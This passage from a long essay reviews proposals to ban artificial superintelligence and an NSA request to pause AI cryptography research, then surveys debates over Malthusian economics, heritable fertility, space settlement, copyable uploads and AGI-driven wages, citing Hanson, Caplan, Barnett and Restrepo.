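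The two sponsors also want to hold AI companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their technology outran their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. A company that stopped alone would lose customers and staff to the others, so competition undermines these promises much as it would undermine a halt among states.

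Sobel introduced a similar bill in the British Parliament in September. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards one could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Government-designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it and for what.

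The draft also prohibits using AI to automate AI research, something OpenAI and Anthropic already do increasingly. Such a ban could slow progress far beyond AI. If the number of human researchers shrinks along with the population, AIs that do research may be the main way to avoid exhaustion. Permanently banning them could therefore gradually stall technology in general, even if no other technology were outlawed.

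The bill has little chance of becoming law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support it, though ministers are exploring narrower measures. It is also a private member's bill, and Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely pass because Parliament gives them so little time. Even if both countries passed their bills, developers elsewhere could carry on, so both bills also aim for an international agreement.

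### The cryptography episode

In late 2026 the US government tried to restrain one narrow line of AI research. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them paused.

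The NSA may have asked for less than a full stop to AI cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the agency wanted to limit such research to tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with it.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and they noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*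 (2026), reported that the statement appeared to confirm that the companies were still running encryption tests. They could run such tests and still follow the narrower version of the NSA's request.

The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued against a slowdown the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to fix their systems. It opposes slowing discovery itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

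Two companies found weaknesses separately, which gives Goldwasser's argument some support. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so anyone capable enough could find them too. But both companies have some of the most capable models in the world, so we can't infer from their success how soon a weaker competitor would succeed. A delay of even one year could be valuable, since Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Her argument is therefore stronger against a permanent halt than against a short pause.

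The episode was also a weak test of what a government could do by force. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so it has more power over these companies than it used here, though it has no such power over Chinese companies.

### The cost of success

A lasting halt to technological progress could eventually be fatal. An institution might stop progress to keep its AI's values from drifting, but Finnveden and colleagues note that if it did so too early, it might be unable to leave Earth "before its doom".

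Other dangers could threaten a halted civilisation long before the ageing Sun does. If its risk of ruin by natural disaster stayed at Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, it would have a 63 per cent chance of being ruined this way within a million years. It would also keep any nuclear weapons it had at the time of the halt.

A society that halted technological progress could also run out of materials. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world's wheat fields depended on nitrate from Chile, which would run out within decades. About ten years later, Fritz Haber found a way to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. A freeze on technology in 1898 would have prohibited Haber's method, and the nitrate would still have run out.

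A civilisation that halted technological progress could still allow research that protected it, but defectors could use that research as cover. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Inspectors who allowed such technology would have to trust the engineers not to direct an asteroid at Earth. The civilisation could instead settle other planets before halting, but until then it would have to survive the inventions that had made a halt seem necessary.

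## Malthusian conditions and whether human birth rates would bring them back

The population could keep growing even if technology stalled. Whether income per person would then fall to subsistence depends on how many children people have once they are rich, and on whether anything could keep that number low forever.

### How population cancels out progress

A simple version of the Malthusian model has one equation for income per head:

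y = A · (X/N)^α

Here y is income per head, A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land and N is the number of people. The exponent α (alpha) is land's share of output, the fraction that landowners would collect as rent in a competitive market. It also determines how much income per head falls as population grows. If α is 0.5, 1 per cent more people on the same land lowers income per head by about 0.5 per cent. In the model, population grows when y is above subsistence and shrinks when y is below it.

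Suppose α is 0.5 and a better plough doubles A. Income per head doubles at first, so more children survive. Once the population has quadrupled, each person has a quarter as much land. The square root of a quarter is a half, which cancels the doubling of A and returns everyone to subsistence. In general, population settles at X · (A/s)^(1/α), where s is subsistence income. Better technology raises the population but leaves long-run income per head at s.

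A plague has the opposite effect. In a post on Econlib (2007), Caplan cites the economic historian Greg Clark's evidence that repeated plagues halved England's population and roughly doubled the survivors' living standards. This is more than the equation predicts, since with an α of 0.5, halving the population raises income by only 41 per cent. For income to double, α would have to be 1, meaning that half as many workers brought in the same harvest. Something besides extra land must have helped, perhaps the animals, tools and buildings that the dead left behind.

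If the amount of land is fixed, income per head grows at roughly the growth rate of technology, A, minus α times the growth rate of population. With an α of 0.5 and a population growing by 1 per cent a year, income per head rises as long as technology improves by more than 0.5 per cent a year. For most of history technology improved far more slowly than that, and population growth could easily keep up, but in the past two centuries it could not. People also began to have fewer children as they got richer, the opposite of what the model assumes. In 2009 Hanson put the world's median income at about five times subsistence, in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib.

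Caplan accepts that more people means less for each in the short run (a couple's income per head drops by a third when their first child is born) but calls the model deeply flawed. He cites the economist Michael Kremer, who argued that larger populations come up with more inventions. In that case A rises with N, which may offset the effect of crowding. This explains well why the world has more people and higher incomes than in 1800, but it no longer applies once there is little left to invent, which is the situation Hanson has in mind.

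### Does the model fit the past?

In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, the historian Bret Devereaux complains about readers who tell him that it made no difference whether peasants lived under Rome or Sparta. They reason that a better-run society would soon have more people, each as poor as before. Devereaux agrees that this follows from the premises, given unlimited time, but thinks the premises rarely held.

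Devereaux's main objection is that farming populations grew too slowly. In the plough example, population has to quadruple before the gain disappears. At 0.1 per cent a year, faster than the world's average growth between the time of Augustus and 1700, that takes almost 1,400 years. Long before then, an invasion, a plague or another invention would probably have changed the situation. He notes that world population has grown more or less continuously since farming began, which suggests that new methods kept raising the ceiling before people reached it.

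He also points out that people want things besides food. Two villages might both get 3,000 calories per person, but one has tiled roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while the other has mud huts and a well. If extra food supports potters and masons rather than soldiers, ordinary people can remain better off even after grain per person has fallen back.

Hanson defended the model's record in the discussion under *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, asking what other theory would explain why income per head hardly grew over a million years. Another participant mentioned that Tuscany took until 1850 to regain its fourteenth-century population, which is hard to explain if population always rises to meet the food supply. The long record of flat income is good evidence that population absorbed most of the gains from invention, but much weaker evidence that any particular society was at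 its limit. Devereaux himself finds "Malthusian interactions" in history, such as the higher wages after the Black Death.

His objection about time matters less for the far future. A delay of a thousand years makes the model a poor guide to the Roman Empire, but it is short compared with the next million years. And if technology stopped improving, new inventions would no longer raise the ceiling.

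### Why Hanson expects a return

Hanson argues that economic growth must eventually fall below the rate at which people can multiply. In another passage quoted on Econlib, he sets the threshold at one doubling per century, about 0.7 per cent a year. As long as enough people are free to choose how many children to have, he expects a substantial part of the population to develop a heritable tendency to grow at least that fast. Based on his count of atoms, the economy could not grow at that rate for ever.

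In his dream-time essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that the low birth rates of rich people are a passing failure to adapt, so they may not prevent a return to Malthusian conditions. He thinks people evolved to use good times to build alliances and reputation that would still be useful in bad times. Modern people live in one very long good time, so they keep spending on status, education and entertainment, and have far fewer children than they could afford. But he names Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons as groups that grow much faster than their neighbours, and if their descendants keep having as many children, they will eventually be the majority.

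Suppose that 1 per cent of a population grows by 3.5 per cent a year while the rest shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The Amish of North America have been growing about as fast as that minority, doubling roughly every twenty years. The minority is outnumbered 99 to 1 at first, but that ratio falls by 4.5 per cent a year, so the two groups are equal in size after ln(99)/0.045, or about 102 years. The total population falls by 39 per cent over the first 74 years and then begins to grow. After two centuries it is eleven times its original size.

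This assumes that everyone born into the minority stays in it. In the table below, a fixed fraction of the minority leaves each year and adopts the majority's birth rate.

| Members who leave each year | Growth of the group | Time until it is half the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% a year | 102 years |
| 1% | 2.5% | 141 years |
| 2% | 1.5% | 248 years |
| 3% | 0.5% | Never; its share levels off at a third |
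| 4% | −0.5% | Never; its share levels off at a ninth |

Even when 3 per cent leave each year, the whole population eventually grows by 0.5 per cent a year, because the group keeps supplying the majority with new members. Departures prevent a return to growth only if they exceed the group's natural increase. (The Amish figure is already net of departures.)

Once population growth resumed, it wouldn't take very long to erase today's prosperity. If land's share, α, were 0.5 and technology stopped improving, population would have to rise 25-fold to cut income per person to a fifth. At one doubling per century, that takes about 460 years. Land's share is much smaller in a modern economy. If it were 0.1, population would have to rise about ten-million-fold, which would take 2,300 years and put some 160 people on every square metre of the planet, oceans included. The equation would no longer hold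 by then, but people would have run out of room.

### Do large families beget large families?

Hanson's argument requires that children take after their parents in how many children they have, whether because of genes or upbringing. They do, but only slightly. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes early work on the British upper classes, in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility was at most 0.21, and only 0.04 in one large sample. The link can also weaken over time. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France, after allowing for socioeconomic differences, the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s.

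Even a modest link could have a large effect if it accumulated. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) changed one part of the United Nations' 2017 population model. In the original, once a country has completed its shift to small families, its fertility fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page let it drift towards the family size that the average child comes from.

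The average child grows up in a larger family than the average woman has. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average is two children per woman, but three of the four children grew up in the bigger family, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. With the spread of family sizes that Collins and Page assume (a Poisson distribution), the average child's family always has one more child than the average woman does. They set heritability, the proportion of the variation that is due to genes, at 0.3, the middle of the 0.2 to 0.4 range that twin and family studies usually find. Fertility then rises by 0.3 children in each thirty-year generation.

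This raises their median projection of world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and of world population from 11.3 to 12.4 billion. Projected fertility in North America rises from 1.85 to 2.67. They put the chance that world population stabilises this century below 5 per cent.

The equation has no upper limit, so after ten generations women would each have three more children. Collins and Page present it as a correction to forecasts for this century, and they assume that no new ways of living will lower fertility again. So far the correction has not made the forecasts more accurate. In 2024 the UN cut its population projection for 2100 to about 10.2 billion, partly because fertility had fallen faster than it expected.

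*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models a population in which children inherit preferences from their parents but pick up lifestyles from other people. A woman inclined towards a small family might have seven children because everybody she knows does. When a small-family lifestyle appears, it spreads rapidly among people like her, and fertility collapses. The people who still want large families then grow as a share of the population, and fertility recovers unless new lifestyles that discourage childbearing keep appearing. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) describes this as a race in which lifestyles have to change faster than natural selection can respond if fertility is to stay low.

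Another objection is that selection might favour small families in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each, and those children might do so much better that the parents end up with more descendants than parents of larger families. Colleran reports in a review that no evidence so far justifies this idea. Collins and Page cite a study which found that people's number of grandchildren rose almost linearly with their number of children.

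The most direct reply to Collins and Page is *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg et al., 2022). It uses surveys from 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for about 60 per cent of the world's births, to compare how many children women born at different times between 1950 and 1989 had had by the age of 30. The number fell in 46 of the 48 countries. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women still have more children than others, but fertility in both groups dropped by about 20 per cent between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. If fertility keeps falling within a group, the group can shrink even if its fertility is still the highest in the world.

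Arenberg and colleagues then show that inheritance may not be enough to prevent population decline, even if one group stays above replacement. In their simplest model, some daughters of high-fertility mothers switch to small families, and nobody switches back. The high-fertility group shrinks if the average number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the fraction who stay in the group, is below one. In an example more favourable to growth, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, of whom 80 per cent stay in the group, while other women have 0.33 daughters, of whom 25 per cent join it. The population still dies out, even though daughters closely resemble their mothers.

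The population shrinks very slowly, however, at about 1.3 per cent per generation. If 85 per cent of the daughters kept their mothers' ways instead of 80, it would grow by about 4 per cent per generation. The example proves that inheritance doesn't guarantee growth, but we can't use it to predict growth or decline, because such a small change reverses the outcome. The most fertile groups are far from shrinking. Amish women have roughly three daughters each, so about two-thirds of the daughters would have to leave before the Amish began to shrink. For such groups, falling birth rates are a more serious threat to Hanson's argument than daughters leaving. The Hutterites, his first example, averaged about ten children per woman in the mid-twentieth century and roughly half that a couple of generations later.

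Dean Spears, who co-wrote the paper, and Michael Geruso also predict a long decline in their book *After the Spike* (2025). They find that fertility has never returned to replacement in countries where women ended up with fewer than 1.9 children on average. This is weaker evidence against Hanson than it looks, because we would not expect a rebound yet even if he were right. In the example with a minority of 1 per cent, the fast-growing group would still be only 9 per cent of the population after fifty years, and the population as a whole would be shrinking by 0.6 per cent a year.

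Hanson has become more doubtful that selection will soon reverse the fall in fertility. In Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that it would do so now when it didn't during the centuries in which Greece and Rome declined. A co-author of the heritability paper replied in the comments that anyone who predicts a long decline has to explain how culture can keep overcoming a force that accumulates with each generation. Hanson also thinks that if the Amish or the ultra-Orthodox Haredim replaced everyone else, their culture would probably drift too.

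That last point counts against his older forecast, since a group that drifts may stop wanting large families. But the forecast requires only that some group be growing in most periods, not that the same group stay fertile for ten thousand years. A new group could start from a few hundred people after an old one had changed its ways. The opposite forecast requires every such group to end up with low fertility. If that happened and population kept falling, humanity would die out.

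Population could instead hold steady, but probably not by chance. Growth of only 0.01 per cent a year multiplies a population by 10^43 in a million years. Some mechanism would have to counteract changes in population size. For example, couples might wait to have children until they could afford a house, so crowding would raise house prices and lower births. This would still be a Malthusian condition by definition, though with a comfortable level of subsistence. It would also give a reproductive advantage to couples who didn't wait.

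### Why space is not an escape

People could settle other planets, but the room available would eventually grow too slowly to keep up with steady population growth. Suppose settlers spread out from Earth in every direction at the speed of light. After t years they would occupy a sphere with a radius of t light-years. Its volume is proportional to t³, so it grows by a fraction 3/t each year. That is 1 per cent a year after 300 years and 0.03 per cent after 10,000 years. A population that kept growing by 1 per cent a year would grow faster than its territory after the first 300 years.

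After 10,000 years at that rate, today's eight billion people would have become about 1.3 × 10^53. Their sphere would have a volume of 4.2 × 10^12 cubic light-years. At the density of stars near the Sun, about one per 250 cubic light-years, it would contain 1.7 × 10^10 stars. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's estimate that the solar system has about 10^57 atoms. At 10^57 atoms per star, the sphere would hold 1.7 × 10^67 atoms. That is roughly 10^14 for each person, about as many as in a single cell, whereas a human body has about 10^28.

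The true number of atoms would be about a tenth of this, because the galaxy is a flat disc and much of the sphere would be nearly empty. Using the higher count, the settlers would be down to one body's worth of atoms each after about 6,700 years, with nothing left for food or houses.

Smaller or cleverer people would only delay a return to Malthusian conditions. Nick Szabo, who writes the blog Unenumerated, suggested that an advanced civilisation might convert atoms into light and store minds in it, since a single photon could perhaps hold 10^30 bits. He admits that this is very speculative, because nobody knows how to break up a proton. Even if it let the same matter support 10^30 times as many people, population growth of 1 per cent a year would use up the gain in about 7,000 years. Szabo agrees that Malthusian conditions would eventually return if people kept competing to reproduce. Memories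 would take few resources to store, but a given amount of energy can process them only so fast, so minds might have to hibernate for longer and longer periods between thoughts.

Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), argues that settlers at the edge of the sphere wouldn't live well, even though they would always have empty worlds ahead of them. He imagines colonists who send out "seeds" from one star to the next, with technology that no longer improves. Those who spend resources on mansions or art launch their next seeds later and fall behind. After hundreds of thousands of years, the leading edge consists only of colonists who put almost everything into moving on. Of the many seeds each colony launches, on average only one survives to found a new colony. Hanson thinks the colonists' lives could still contain value and happiness.

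The colonists would be poor because they were in a race, even if they had more land than they could use. The race would start only if enough colonists with different temperaments left before anybody could stop them. Hanson estimates that there is at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants well, so the chapter describes a possibility more than a forecast. The calculation about the sphere depends only on the speed-of-light limit and continued population growth.

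### Wei Dai's list of escapes

In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai responded to Hanson with *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, which listed six ways people might avoid subsistence. He wanted to know whether all six were unlikely enough to justify Hanson's forecast, and didn't claim that any of them was likely. Two depend on who holds power. A singleton could limit births everywhere, or strong defences could let each country limit its own. Hanson replied that the second would protect incomes only in the countries that limited births, and might not keep the world's median income high.

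Dai's third escape relies on capital. A nation with too many people and too few machines might lose wealth and power to its neighbours, and have to limit births to keep up. He believed this was why China adopted its one-child policy. Hanson first told him to learn more growth theory. Later, on Overcoming Bias, he replied that in the distant past the largest possible population probably produced the largest total output, but wasn't the best for fighting neighbours. He thought that today the mix of people and capital that maximises total output is closer to the best mix for conflict too.

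If α is 0.5 in the Malthusian equation, such a nation would have the largest surplus for its army, after everyone has received a subsistence income, if it stopped population growth at a quarter of the maximum. Output per head would then be twice subsistence. Dai is right that rivalry might limit births, but the surplus would go into weapons, and most people could still be living at subsistence.

That is close to the distinction Hanson drew in the discussion. His forecast is mostly about median income because he thinks theory makes clearer predictions about medians than about averages. Dai replied that this seemed like a bias if people cared about the average. One person with half of the world's income could preserve a good deal of wild nature while everyone else lived at subsistence. Hanson put the current median at five to ten times subsistence and the current average at about twenty times,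 so the gap is already large. If a few families owned all the land, they would receive half of all output as rent under the equation with an α of 0.5. Population would grow until wages fell to subsistence, and average income would stay at twice subsistence indefinitely.

The fourth way to escape Malthusian conditions is unlimited growth, either through new physics or by getting ever more value from the same matter. One commenter suggested sending surplus people into newly created universes. Hanson answered that being able to create a universe doesn't mean being able to move 10^70 creatures into it.

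Dai called the fifth "selfish memes". A meme is an idea or habit that spreads from person to person, and one that persuades people to spend their time spreading it instead of raising children has an advantage over one that doesn't. Someone who campaigns for a cause instead of having a family may win more converts than they could have had children. Hanson asked why having children couldn't also be a good way to spread a meme. The Amish seem to do this, since they pass on their faith mainly by raising large families in it. Dai replied that a new meme could appear at any time and draw resources away from childbearing. Kolk and his co-authors modelled this same competition between lifestyles and selection, and nobody knows which would prevail over thousands of years.

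The last possible escape is through regular disasters, such as plagues or wars. If these killed enough people, each survivor would have more land and could live above bare survival. One commenter objected that this keeps the worst part of Malthus's scenario, because many people would still die before they could have children. In the model, a higher death rate raises the income at which a population just replaces itself, so people would be richer and die younger but still live under Malthusian conditions.

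### Caplan's reply

Caplan accepted Hanson's forecast for flesh-and-blood people on Econlib in September 2009, but added that no particular person would have to be poor. A couple worried about their neighbours' large families can have fewer children and put the money they save in a trust that buys land and other assets that gain value as population rises. Their descendants will make up a shrinking share of humanity, but they won't die out as long as they have enough children to replace themselves.

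In the Malthusian equation, population growth lowers wages but raises the income from land. With an α of 0.5, a 25-fold rise in population cuts wages to a fifth and raises the rent on each acre fivefold. A family that lived on rent and never divided its land among more heirs would therefore become much richer as the rest of the population grew.

Caplan also objects to the idea that most people would be forced into drudgery. Entertainment and art would be cheap and children expensive, so someone who had one child fewer could buy an enormous amount of fun with the money. On this view, typical people in Hanson's future live at subsistence because they care more about children than we do, and an unusual person who preferred something else could have it.

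His plan requires families to replace themselves, which low-fertility families now often fail to do. With 1.5 children per woman, each generation is only about three-quarters the size of the last, and a million people would shrink to one after about fifty generations. Heirs would also marry outsiders, as a reader pointed out, so the habit of having small families might not be passed down with the money. And an eccentric can choose fun over a child only if a typical wage covers more than basic needs, which depends on how far subsistence turns out to be above bare survival.

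Another reader doubted that the rich few could keep their property. After several generations the descendants of large families would vastly outnumber them, and would probably vote to share the wealth. If everyone got an equal share and the population kept growing, the shares would shrink until the former owners were living at subsistence too.

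## Competition among minds that can be copied

Human populations grow slowly even when people want large families. A woman can have about one child a year, the child takes about fifteen years to grow up, and learning a profession takes several more. Copying would remove these limits. An upload that copied itself on Monday could have a fully trained colleague at work on Tuesday, and the colleague could make a copy too. Each new mind would cost only the computer it ran on, electricity and cooling.

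Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories built the hardware and somebody paid for it. If their number doubled every week, a thousand uploads would become a billion in twenty weeks. Bostrom adds that a government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt, however well its economy was doing.

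### How wages fall to running cost

Hanson illustrates the effect on wages with an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind either way whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start without her savings, her husband or her job. She would probably agree if she expected the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If wages were high enough, she might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its own hardware and repay it from its earnings. A shortage of savings therefore wouldn't stop the copying, as long as lenders expected a profit. The copying would continue until the wage for contract lawyers fell to about the lowest that any one upload would accept for a copy. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of that upload.

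Suppose a million contract lawyers earn $80 an hour, and an upload costs $5 an hour to run. Clients buy more legal work as it gets cheaper, and the wage halves each time the number of lawyers quadruples.

| Number of lawyers | Hourly wage | Wage minus running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $80 | $75 |
| 4 million | $40 | $35 |
| 16 million | $20 | $15 |
| 64 million | $10 | $5 |
| 256 million | $5 | $0 |

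Making another copy stays profitable until the number of lawyers has doubled eight times, which takes eight months at one doubling a month. Lawyers as a group then earn 16 times as much as before, but each earns a sixteenth of the earlier wage, and a human lawyer has to work for $5 an hour to compete.

Hanson developed the argument in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls an upload an "em". He told Gizmodo that the wage would also have to cover the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it took to get a second upload to compete with the first. Training that cost $10 million would add only ten cents per copy if 100 million copies shared it, so rare talent would no longer earn much extra. In a passage from the book that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson expects employers to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than today, because lawyers would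 no longer cost more than janitors.

The same passage states two assumptions: enough uploads are willing to copy themselves, and they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. Few people today would want to create a copy that had to live on almost nothing, but Hanson argued in his 1994 article that a few willing uploads would be enough. If most of the lawyers in the example stopped copying themselves at $20 an hour and a handful carried on, copies of that handful would make up at least 240 million of the final 256 million. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with unusually low demands.

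But selection wouldn't favour copying for its own sake. Uploads who made copies just because they liked having them around would run out of money. Hanson expects the lineages that earn the most over the long run to win, which means they would keep only the leisure that made them more productive.

### What subsistence buys

For an upload, subsistence means being able to pay for hardware, power, cooling and a connection to the outside world. An upload at subsistence needn't feel hungry or cold, and a simulated mansion might cost hardly more to run than a simulated shed. But an upload that couldn't pay its rent would lose its computer and stop running. Hanson thought some people would dread this as death, while others would find it no worse than having been too drunk to remember a party. He expected selection to favour the second attitude.

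An upload would also have to pay for time off, because it needs its hardware while it rests. If it earned exactly its running cost for each hour of work, it could never stop working. If it earned 50 per cent more, it could afford half an hour of rest for every hour of work, but at 1 per cent more it could afford only 36 seconds. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book, Bayesian Investor therefore asks which of these figures Hanson means by "near subsistence", and thinks he hints at 50 per cent. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias took the book's wage figure to be about double the hardware cost, and objected that by Hanson's own reasoning competition should remove the whole margin.

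The remaining margin would depend on the number of independent sellers. If a single family of copies controlled all the trained lawyers in the example, it would make the most money by stopping at 64 million. Each would then earn $10 an hour, twice the running cost, and the family's profit would be $320 million an hour. If two families separately decided how many copies to make, the standard model of competition among a few sellers gives a wage of about $6.67. With ten families, the wage would be about $5.26, only 5 per cent above running cost. Hanson's conclusion therefore requires only moderately free entry, but it fails if one family can keep all the others out of a trade.

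### Limits on copying

Governments could also restrict copying. *Superintelligence 17* summarises Bostrom's later view that population will probably grow to the limit of resources if new minds draw on a common pool, but needn't if their parents have to provide for them. Suppose the law required every new copy to own $1 million in shares. At a 5 per cent return, the copy would receive $50,000 a year. Running it day and night at $5 an hour would cost $43,800 a year, so it would never have to work.

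Such a law would have to apply nearly everywhere. Hanson agrees that a minimum wage could raise wages, but clients could send their legal work to a country without one. He also warned in 1994 that if one country banned uploads, another would develop them, and that even a world government might miss copying hidden by cryptography. Thieves would have a strong reason to copy uploads illegally, because a single stolen copy might be turned into millions working as slaves on hidden computers. A singleton could enforce limits more easily than separate countries could, but it would have to inspect any computer powerful enough to run a mind.

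### Families that act as one

Some groups of copies might cooperate so closely that ordinary individuals couldn't compete with them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) defined a superorganism as a group of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. Its main advantage is that it can delete members freely. It could save a worker's state when the worker is concentrating best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterward.

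Suppose an ordinary upload sleeps eight hours a day and works the other sixteen at an average of 60 per cent of its peak, doing the equivalent of 9.6 peak hours of work. A superorganism that restarted a fresh copy every hour would get 24 peak hours from the same computer. If its members bid for hardware until the rent equalled what they produced, an ordinary upload could earn only 40 per cent of its rent. The superorganism could also try different ways of teaching a skill on thousands of copies, keep the best copy and delete the rest. Because its members shared aims, it could limit its own copying to protect its profits without needing a court to enforce the limit.

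Many people might be willing to join. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers questioned accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey had no question about deleting one copy while another carries on, which might be harder to accept.

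Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias) that contracts and property rights could provide most of these gains. Before making a copy, an upload could agree that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay. He also argued that close agreement on values is common in small teams but rare in large organisations, because it is hard to maintain. A superorganism that kept returning to one saved mind would lose much of what its copies had learned in different jobs, since there may be no easy way to merge the copies.

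This last point matters most for long, varied work. A lawyer who has spent six months on a case would forget it if restored to last year's saved state, although Shulman's method allows new saves along the way. Less would be lost in short, repetitive jobs. A contract might not be enough for those jobs, because a copy that agreed to be deleted could try to escape later the same day. Superorganisms therefore seem likely to do well in some trades, but the argument doesn't show that a few of them would take over the world.

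### AI workers that are not copies of people

The argument about wages applies to any workers whose numbers can grow quickly and who can replace people, which would include AGI as well as uploads. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, estimates a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, though he calls these estimates guesses.

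He starts from a standard equation for output:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

L is labour, including AI workers, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land and other resources that investment can't increase, and A is technology. The exponents add up to 1. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies labour by a thousand and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 6 per cent of their old level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages only halve, and doubling A is enough to make up for it.

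Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI, while technology is improving quickly. Once technology approaches its physical limits, it can no longer offset the shortage of land and energy, which pushes wages down. With the exponents above, labour and capital would have to grow about ten-trillion-fold to cut wages by 95%. That is 43 doublings, which would take a thousand years at recent growth rates but 43 years if the economy doubled every year.

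When all workers are human, wages can't stay below the cost of the food a person needs, because workers would die and labour would become scarce. With AI workers, the floor becomes the cost of running them. If land earns more when used for computers than for wheat, food becomes expensive, and a day's work might no longer pay for a day's meals. Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work at which they are least bad relative to machines. Barnett accepts this but points out that it guarantees only a job, which could pay less than the price of food.

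The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more optimistic conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In his model of an economy with AGI and ever more computing power, each person's wage is at most the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. If replacing a nurse for an hour uses computing power that could otherwise produce $40 worth of goods, the nurse can't earn more than $40 for that hour. But he concludes that total wages would be higher than before AGI. He reasons that a small group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they were earning less than that in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone efficiently.

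The proof requires that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in a zone without AI would also need land and fuel, and the owners of data centres might outbid them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that total income from wages and land would still rise. Landowners would therefore be better protected than people who only earned wages. He and Barnett differ mainly over how scarce such resources will be, because wages in Barnett's equation wouldn't fall as labour and capital grew together if it included no fixed resources.

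Some work might also escape the competition because customers want a person to do it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement audiences pay to see. The economist Tyler Cowen expects the rich to employ many people as coaches, companions and servants. Restrepo thinks that enough computing power could make up for almost any lack of human touch. But he thinks people may keep many jobs that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps in hospitality or live performance. As Fortune (2026) put it, most of what people do for a living "simply isn't important enough to bother replacing". In Restrepo's model, the wages for such jobs are too low for automation to be worthwhile.

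Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would gain from further automation, because Restrepo compares full automation with none, and today's economy is already partly automated. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. In Restrepo's own model, if AI learns the last task that only a certain group of workers can do, and computing power is plentiful, the group's wage drops at once to the value of the computing power that could replace them.

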